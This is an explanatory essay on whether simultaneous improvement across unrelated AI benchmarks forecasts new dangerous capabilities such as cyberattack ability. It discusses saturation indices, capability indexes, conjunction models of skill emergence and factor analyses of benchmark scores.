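# Does simultaneous improvement across unrelated AI benchmarks forecast new dangerous capabilities?

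## What the question means and the terms it needs

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. One benchmark might consist of mathematics problems, another of bugs to fix in real software, and another of chores on a simulated computer desktop. Although these tasks have little in common, a new model often beats its predecessor on most of them at once. Some of the same models are also gaining abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Testing for those abilities takes more time and expert labour than running ordinary benchmarks, so a broad rise in ordinary scores would be a useful warning if it reliably came before a new dangerous ability.

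*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, compared Astra with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works through a command line. They also rose from 94.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The question is whether someone who had seen only these scores should have expected Astra, or the model after it, to do something dangerous that Sol could not, and if so, how soon.

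In the same announcement as Astra's general scores, OpenAI reported that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of the model explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Outsiders therefore learned of the dangerous ability at almost the same time as the general scores.

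### Three senses of "simultaneous improvement"

Models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on another, a pattern called correlated levels. Correlated levels are weak evidence of anything, because two quantities that both rise over the years will correlate even if they are unrelated.

Correlated changes are a stricter condition, in which the steps from one model to the next must correlate. If every release added exactly 5 points in mathematics and 3 in coding, the levels would correlate perfectly, but the steps would not correlate at all, because neither would vary. Changes correlate only if releases with unusually large steps in mathematics also tend to have unusually large steps in coding.

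A joint above-trend jump happens when a single model release beats its expected scores on benchmarks from several different domains. If releases usually add 5 points on one benchmark and 3 on another, a release that adds 15 and 11 is a joint jump. A release that adds 6 and 3 is ordinary, even though both scores went up.

Only a jump gives the forecaster new information when a model is released, because correlations in levels and in changes describe past models and were already known. A jump can only be measured against an expected score, which the forecaster can base on the release date, the computing power used in training, or the model's scores on other tests. The residual is the gap between the actual and expected scores, so it depends on which expectation the forecaster uses.

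So the four gains above do not establish that Astra made a joint jump. OpenAI's own table has evidence on both sides. The score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. But the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. That index barely changed even though the release crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk.

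### Saturation and the capability index

A gain of 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond looks small, but Sol had left only 5.4 points to gain. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a measurement. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance alone might move it. With R for the result, their saturation index is

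exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart.

GPQA Diamond has about 200 questions, and the five best scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%, a gap of 2.3 points. The method deliberately counts the 200 questions as about 14, the square root, which gives a standard error of 8.3 points. R, the gap divided by the standard error, is then 0.28, and the index is 0.93, which falls in the top category, "very high" saturation. If the method counted all 200 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the index would be 0.34.

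Using their standard setting, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. That count depends on the discount. When they removed it, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. They also distinguish saturation, which leaves a benchmark little room to measure further improvement, from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores far below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

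Scores on a saturated benchmark cannot jump along with scores on other benchmarks, however much the model has improved, so early warning has to come from harder tests. These tests are often new and have few past scores, so there is hardly any trend to compare a model's results against.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, works around this by placing many benchmarks on a common scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability index: one number per model, which the group estimates from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

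score = sigmoid(a × (C − D)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, even though most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

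Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6, and 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97. Since e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1 / 1.38, or 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it.

If the model improves by five points, to 155, the formula gives 88% on ARC-AGI and 68% on WeirdML, which are gains of 16 and 9 percentage points. If a much stronger model improves by the same amount, from 170 to 175, its ARC-AGI score rises by less than half a percentage point. Raw percentage gains are therefore a poor guide to how large a jump was, or whether there was one.

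The index also makes the joint jump easier to define. If a model does better than expected across the board, its C rises above the trend in C. If it does better on only one benchmark, most of the unexpected gain shows up as a residual on that benchmark. This assumes that a single number can represent a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true, though it predicts most scores fairly well. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, so a model trained narrowly in hacking could become dangerous without its ECI rising.

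### What makes a capability dangerous

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. The severe cases are mainly in cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research.

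An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model completes a task, while a dangerous-capability test measures what the model changes for a particular actor, compared with the tools that actor already has. Testers therefore use a variety of methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand; uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task; automated tests; and assessments by outside groups.

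Different methods of assessing dangerous capabilities can give different results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where mid-2025 models made no significant difference to who completed the work. Writing the protocol was only one of several obstacles, and it was the only one the model had reduced. Physical obstacles are even greater for nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium that a model can't supply. A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, so general skill probably turns into dangerous skill fastest there.

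Cybersecurity complicates the question because its danger tests look just like benchmarks. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Sol scored 78.5% on it and Astra 100%. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the preceding three months, to rule out memorised answers, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. Expert assessors then found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing inside hardened browsers. Forecasting cyber ability from a joint rise in "unrelated" benchmarks is partly circular if ExploitBench is one of them. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index, and many of its benchmarks are not in the general ECI, which makes it easier to test such forecasts fairly.

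### Leading and coincident indicators

Economists have long distinguished leading indexes from coincident ones by their timing. According to The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, the turning points of a leading index have historically come before those of the economy as a whole, and the turning points of a coincident index at about the same time. Both kinds correlate with the economy, often strongly, so telling them apart requires dates. A correlation across models between general scores and dangerous abilities doesn't include dates, so even a high one can't show whether the scores rise before the abilities appear or at the same time.

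For any one finished model, general scores are almost inevitably coincident, because the developer completes training and then runs the mathematics, coding and cyber tests on the same model within a short period. Anthropic, for instance, took the results in its Mythos Preview card from the final version of the model unless it stated otherwise. If the mathematics results arrive a week before the cyber results, that reflects only the testing schedule. Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, has to come from an earlier model.

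The most obvious source for a forecast is an earlier release, since its scores are public. A jump across unrelated benchmarks in a model released in spring might predict a new dangerous capability in the model released that autumn, and the lead time would be the gap between the two releases.

A developer can also forecast a planned large model's capabilities by training a small model with the same recipe and extrapolating. Ho and colleagues did something close to this with three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slopes differed between families. On the paper's scale, where GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5, ten times the compute adds about 0.46 in one family and 0.28 in another. So a forecast from small models needs the slope for that recipe.

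The last candidate is a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Early signs during Mythos Preview's training led Anthropic to add a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use began, six weeks before it published the system card. Outsiders do not normally see checkpoints, so only the developer gets this kind of lead time.

A warning can come before a model's release but after the model has gained the capability. On August 7, 2026, about four weeks before Astra's launch, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. The statement gave the public about a month to prepare for the release, but OpenAI made it after evaluating Astra internally, so any such capabilities were already present.

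### What a positive answer would require

According to lecture notes from the University at Albany's *Leading Economic Indicators*, economists check whether an indicator's lead is long and consistent, whether it gives false signals, how smooth it is and how promptly the data arrive. For benchmark scores, these checks reduce to three requirements.

A joint jump in scores on unrelated benchmarks counts as a forecast only if it occurs in a model that lacks the dangerous capability, and the capability then appears in a later model, with enough time in between for somebody to act.

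Simultaneous improvement also has to forecast better than simple extrapolation of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Suppose that an ability appears at a capability of 3.2 and that the best model now stands at 2.65. The trend then puts the ability one year away. If the next release lands 0.2 units above the trend, the expected date becomes 0.2 / 0.55 of a year earlier, a little over four months. But extrapolating from the new point gives the same revised date whether or not the gain was spread over many domains, so the breadth of the gain has to add further information. It might show that the improvement is real and not the product of tuning to one test, or new abilities might follow broad jumps sooner than the new level alone would suggest.

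Finally, the rate of false alarms has to be tolerable. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in their index and ran it on simulated data that contained none. It raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. At that rate, an alarm could reasonably prompt another week of cyber tests but would be a poor reason to halt a training run.

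## Why many scores rise together, and when that could precede a new ability

Whether a simultaneous rise in scores is a warning sign depends on why the scores rise together. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Greg Burnham starts from that table in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and offers two explanations, which he calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

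### Deep and contingent worlds

In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and the developer has to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

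AI has looked both narrow and general at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

In the deep world, a dangerous ability that nobody is trying to train still appears once the underlying ability is high enough, so general scores help predict when. In the contingent world, it stays absent however much the other scores rise, until somebody trains models for it or for something that overlaps with it. Customers pay for models that find and fix bugs, and finding a bug is part of exploiting one, so cyberattack ability would probably rise in either world. That makes it a poor test of which world is real.

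Ordinary scores don't settle the matter either. If a developer doubled its training budget every year and split the money among twenty unrelated skills, all twenty scores would rise every year, and a statistical analysis would find one dominant dimension, which would measure the budget. Burnham found one dominant dimension in real scores, along with a much weaker one on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as good at agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools) and worse at vision and mathematics. Burnham reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but they could be buying that data even if training on it also improved unrelated skills.

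The cause could easily be a mixture, with some skills improving each other and others needing separate investment. To the extent that the broad rise depends on separate investment, it lasts only as long as the funding continues.

### A hard task that general capability has not yet reached

If one underlying ability largely determines scores across tasks, the formula from Ho and colleagues shows the simplest way general scores could provide a warning. For example, an ordinary benchmark might have a difficulty of 1.5 and a dangerous task a difficulty of 2.6, both with a slope of 4, while capability grows by 0.55 units a year. When capability reaches 1.5, the model scores 50% on the ordinary benchmark. On the dangerous task, capability minus difficulty is −1.1. Multiplying by the slope gives −4.4, so the model scores 1 / (1 + e^4.4), or about 1%.

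| Years elapsed | Capability | Ordinary benchmark | Dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.775 | 75% | 4% |
| 1 | 2.050 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.325 | 96% | 25% |
| 2 | 2.600 | 99% | 50% |

Capability climbs at a constant rate, and the ordinary benchmark gives two years' notice. During the second year, though, the ordinary benchmark score rises by only 9 points while the score on the dangerous task rises by 40. Anyone watching only the ordinary benchmark would think progress was slowing just as the danger was growing fastest.

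The two-year estimate depends on a growth rate and a difficulty that are both uncertain. With the growth rates at the ends of the paper's confidence interval, 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the wait would be 2.4 or 1.6 years. The difficulty is harder to estimate because a score near zero gives so little information about it. If a test has 50 tasks and the model has a 1.2% chance on each, it will fail all 50 more than half the time. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the danger look further off than it is. If the true difficulty were 2.3 instead of 2.6, the model would reach 50% about six and a half months sooner.

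In this model, breadth only makes the estimate of capability more reliable. It does not change the forecast that follows from that estimate.

A network can also gain an ability abruptly while its general scores improve smoothly, even without the effects of scoring rules and loss thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) describes a "skill quantization" model in which a network learns discrete skills one at a time, starting with the most common. Its total error is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. If a dangerous skill accounts for 0.1% of the training text, total error falls by only 0.1 percentage points when the network learns it. Using general scores to forecast when the network will learn the skill would therefore require knowing where the skill falls in the order of learning.

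### Abilities that need several skills at once

Broad improvement matters in its own right if the dangerous ability needs several different skills together. Suppose an attack requires a model to understand unfamiliar code, write a working exploit and plan around obstacles. If the model manages each of these half the time, and the three succeed or fail independently, the attack works 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Raising the success rate of one skill to 90% would bring this to 22.5%, while raising all three to 90% would bring it to 73%.

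That comparison overstates the benefit of broad improvement, because raising three skills is three times as much improvement as raising one. Spreading the same total gain of 0.4 evenly brings each skill to 0.63, and the attack then works 25% of the time, only slightly more than the 22.5% from putting the whole gain into one skill. The distribution matters much more when one skill lags far behind. With skills at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the attack works 9% of the time, while three skills at the same average of 0.67 give 30%. So the forecaster mainly needs to know whether the weakest necessary skill has improved. Usually nobody knows which skill that is, but a jump across many domains is more likely to have included it.

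*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* puts the same idea into a model of learning over time. The 2023 paper, which studied image-generating diffusion models on a synthetic task, assumes that a model has a fixed chance *p* of acquiring each basic ability at each step of training. The chance that it has all *n* of them by step *t* is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the model has an even chance of having one given ability by step 7, all four in a set by step 18, and all sixteen in a larger set by step 30. Individual skills come well before the combination, but each fourfold increase in the number of skills adds only about twelve steps. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts a similar delay as models scale up. In that theory, scaling a model up tenfold makes it about as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and another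 tenfold increase extends that competence to groups of four. If a dangerous ability needed four ordinary skills at once, a model would become competent at the separate skills at a hundredth of the scale needed for the combination. However, the theory treats the skills in a piece of text as a random draw, and the skills behind a weapon or an intrusion are hardly random.

A long task also requires every step to succeed. If steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one with 99% step accuracy completes it 82% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes how much small gains in step accuracy increase the length of task a model can complete. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is its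 step accuracy. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one point on a nearly saturated test of short tasks can therefore accompany a tenfold increase in the length of attack a model can complete.

If all 20 steps draw on the same skill, the forecaster needs only that skill's score, and a broad rise adds no information. A broad rise matters when different steps need different skills. If a model starts at 90% on every step and improves to 99% on only ten of them, it completes the task 32% of the time, compared with 82% if it improves to 99% on all twenty.

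### Do the parts fail independently?

All of these calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if success on one part doesn't change the chance of success on another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 19 models that had to complete chains of up to 20 linked jobs using simulated web services. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate jobs gave a predicted completion rate of 41.4% for the longest chains, but the models completed 74.4% of them.

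Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last job and the earlier results it depends on. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made 14 tool calls, so the twenty jobs did not require twenty separate steps. The other likely cause is that a model that can handle the early jobs in a simulated world can usually handle the later ones. In 77% of the failed runs on the longest chains, the model did the work correctly but returned a faulty final answer, and nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine worlds.

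*LEAD* (2026) found that errors were similarly concentrated in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but at a few hard steps OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 went wrong more than half the time on the larger versions. Taking a majority vote over many attempts did not help, because the models kept making the same mistakes. Getting better at the easy steps does not help a model past a hard one. The hard steps often differed between models, so a successor might get past its predecessor's hard step even though the predecessor's average score did not predict this.

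Two skills can also work together less often than they would if their successes were independent. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gave small language models new skills through soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input. For example, one skill shifts the digits of 26647378 to give 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits. In a separate set of record-editing tasks, the researchers combined only skills that worked at least 90% of the time alone, so a pair would work at least 81% of the time if their successes were independent. When a model had to apply both skills in one call, the average success rate was between 1.1% and 7.6%. When it applied one skill, wrote out the result and applied the other in a second call, it succeeded at least 99% of the time.

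Even a successful pairing could depend on which skills were trained together. On two models, skills combined with the partners they were trained alongside about 98% and 95% of the time, but with separately trained versions of the same operations only 13% and 0.5% of the time. These were artificial skills on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and an agent that writes down its intermediate results is closer to the two-call condition. Still, the experiment shows that having every component of an ability doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

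A model's earlier mistakes can also cause further ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments by Sinha and colleagues that found this effect, which disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 2,518 agent runs, many of which never got back on track after the first error, and the agents seldom noticed what they had done wrong. This evidence is observational, so harder tasks may explain some of the pattern. If failure to recover is the main limit on long tasks, a model that learns to notice its own mistakes could handle much longer tasks with little change in its accuracy on short ones.

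A separate debate concerns the curves METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, uses to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant for each minute of human task time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord abandoned that hypothesis in 2026, after new curve fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on.

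Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curves cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% risk. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks, so the apparent hourly risk falls from 30% to 24% to 19%, even though it is constant within every task. Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk is constant, a model should be as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. On METR's older data, five frontier models succeeded in both runs of the shorter task more often than this predicts, which is inconsistent with a constant or falling risk under Zhao's assumptions. On the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a clear result could mean only that human time is a loose measure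 of difficulty.

The case for breadth does not depend on the skills being exactly independent. If three skills each work 50% of the time, all three work together between 0% and 50% of the time, however they are related. Raising one to 90% leaves that range unchanged, while raising all three to 90% moves it to between 70% and 90%. The argument does depend on each skill working as well in combination as it does alone, and the soft-prompt experiment is a clear case where that fails. The conjunction model is a decent reason to take broad jumps more seriously than narrow ones, but I would not trust it to predict when a new ability will appear.

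### Rising correlation as a warning in other systems

Researchers who study ecosystems, disease and markets watch for co-movement because it can precede a crisis. *Correlations, Risk and Crisis* (Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina, 2009) reviewed groups of similar systems under a shared strain, including people, mice, plants and the thirty largest companies on the British stock market, and found that correlation and variance typically both increased before obvious symptoms of crisis appeared. The related theory of early-warning signals, reviewed in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), assumes a stable equilibrium that some slowly changing pressure is eroding. Near the tipping point, the system takes longer to recover from each disturbance, so its fluctuations grow and persist. AI models do not clearly meet that assumption, because successive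 releases are different systems that developers have deliberately improved, and their scores have no resting level to return to after a disturbance. A shared upward trend also produces correlation even when no transition is approaching. The signals have a poor record even in ecology. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found that most indicators did no better than chance on nine lakes, though those combining several measurements did slightly better. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo the transition.

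### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Burnham proposes testing for the deep world with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. If scores on it rise with general capability, one underlying ability probably explains them. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the sample of benchmarks. A developer is better placed to run the test, because it could leave one domain out of a model's specialised training, improve the model in every other domain, and see whether the omitted skill improves too.

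Testers could distinguish the threshold model from the conjunction model by comparing two AI systems with the same capability index but different strengths. The systems should do about equally well on the dangerous task if only general capability matters, but the one that is weak in a necessary skill should do worse if the task is a conjunction. Testers can also supply one component of the task, for example by telling a system where the flaw in a program is. A large rise in successful attacks would mean finding flaws was the bottleneck, and that the next system to improve at finding them could become dangerous quickly.

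The most direct evidence would come from timing. If broad jumps in scores are more informative than narrow ones, dangerous abilities should appear sooner after broad jumps than after narrow jumps that raise the capability index by the same amount. A fair comparison has to include jumps that were not followed by a dangerous ability. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that when researchers select systems because they collapsed, chance fluctuations before the collapse can look like warnings. Studying only the AI releases that turned out to be dangerous would carry the same risk.

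## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

The deep and contingent explanations both start from the observation that scores on different benchmarks rise together. To measure how closely they do so, researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. AI researchers analyze models' benchmark scores instead of people's test scores.

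### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that percentages and chess-style ratings are comparable. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with vision scores at 0.5.

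The next step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. The best weighted sum gives mathematics and coding a weight of 0.61 each and vision a weight of 0.50. Its variance is 2.21, or 74% of the total. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component and its variance an eigenvalue. The second component, with an eigenvalue of 0.59, contrasts vision with the other two benchmarks, so a model scores high on it if it is better at vision than its mathematics and coding scores would predict. The third, which contrasts mathematics with coding, has an eigenvalue of 0.20.

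Researchers usually interpret the first component as general capability because all its weights are positive. A large first component is mostly another way of describing a high average correlation. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%, of the variance.

Factor analysis in the strict sense differs slightly from principal component analysis because it is meant to exclude variation specific to each benchmark, including measurement noise, and describe only what the benchmarks share. The percentages from the two methods are not exactly comparable for this reason.

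### How many factors to keep

A table with 12 benchmarks always yields 12 components, so researchers need a rule for deciding which to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. This keeps too many components in small samples, because random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis instead generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones.

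The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis can retain different numbers of factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed six benchmarks on which only nine models had complete scores. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, which is above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1 but below the 1.92 threshold from the random tables, so parallel analysis kept only the first factor.

Studies disagree on the number of factors partly because their methods differ. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using the Hull method, which weighs goodness of fit against simplicity, they found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Ilić and Gignac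 (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking mental tests, and parallel analysis suggested a single factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and a target for total variance.

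Both older results need qualifying because the three-factor model and Ilić and Gignac's one-factor model fit the data badly. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a fit index where 0.95 is a common standard, although a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples produced much the same three factors. The one-factor model fit acceptably only after Ilić and Gignac added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, as well as three extra links between particular pairs of tests. In that final model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

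Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). So a developer can improve one broad ability at the expense of another, at least in models of that era.

Recent studies of stronger models mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. In Zhu's analysis of 12 benchmarks, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and three different rules all kept one factor. These two results are not independent, since both use scores from the leaderboard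 run by the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu's sample is also limited, because only 96 of the 421 entries with enough data to include had all 12 scores, and the same model can appear several times at different reasoning settings.

The variation that a one-factor model leaves out may not all be noise. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. With the linear methods, which made the smallest errors, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did. On the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, the squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where 1 is the benchmark's total variance. This gain is small, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees.

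Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found a second dimension useful. They collected 84 models' scores on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the table filled, then hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them. They did this most accurately when they described each model with two numbers. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance. They could use a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the rest of its public scores with a median error of 3.9 percentage points.

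The number of factors therefore depends a good deal on the method, but the dominance of the first one in recent models doesn't.

### Where a single number misses

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap is surprisingly small, but 0.68 is not very high for forecasting. Its square is 0.46, so ranks on one benchmark account for less than half of the variation in ranks on a typical benchmark from another category.

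Even these correlations may be inflated. A pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

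Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a more direct test, because it uses one number per model, a capability index, to predict every score. They fitted the index to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. The index explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

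The prediction errors vary by developer and type of benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic was optimising more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

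Epoch AI published an analysis of largely the same data in which Burnham found a weaker second dimension that supports the same conclusion. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. The dimension is only borderline significant under parallel analysis, but the pattern is harder to dismiss because it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

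The first component in Burnham's data accounts for about half the variance, far less than in the two Artificial Analysis studies. The choice of tests is probably part of the reason. Burnham's set includes video, desktop tasks and a factory-building game, while the other two studies left out the leaderboard's only benchmark with images. Missing scores also complicate the comparison, because Burnham estimated them from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate patterns already in the data.

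For someone worried about a particular danger, the models whose scores the factors predict poorly matter more than the average fit, because a model trained narrowly in hacking would be one of them.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Most of these studies pool models from different years. Krakauer instead asked whether the first component has changed over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

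Krakauer then analysed shorter periods separately. The share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for those from April to September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. According to Krakauer, companies in the first period all relied on larger models and more data, and later began to specialise.

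The samples are too small to establish this. The fall from 92% to 77% compares seven models with seven others, and the 64% comes from four models. The fall is equivalent to a drop in average correlation from 0.90 to about 0.71, but with seven models, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.1 to 0.95, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Saturation may also have contributed. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models near a benchmark's ceiling have less room to differ, which weakens correlations even if nobody specialises.

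Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But some of the negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the component. If five benchmarks have equal weight in it, each model's remaining scores add up to zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark must be below average on at least one other. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

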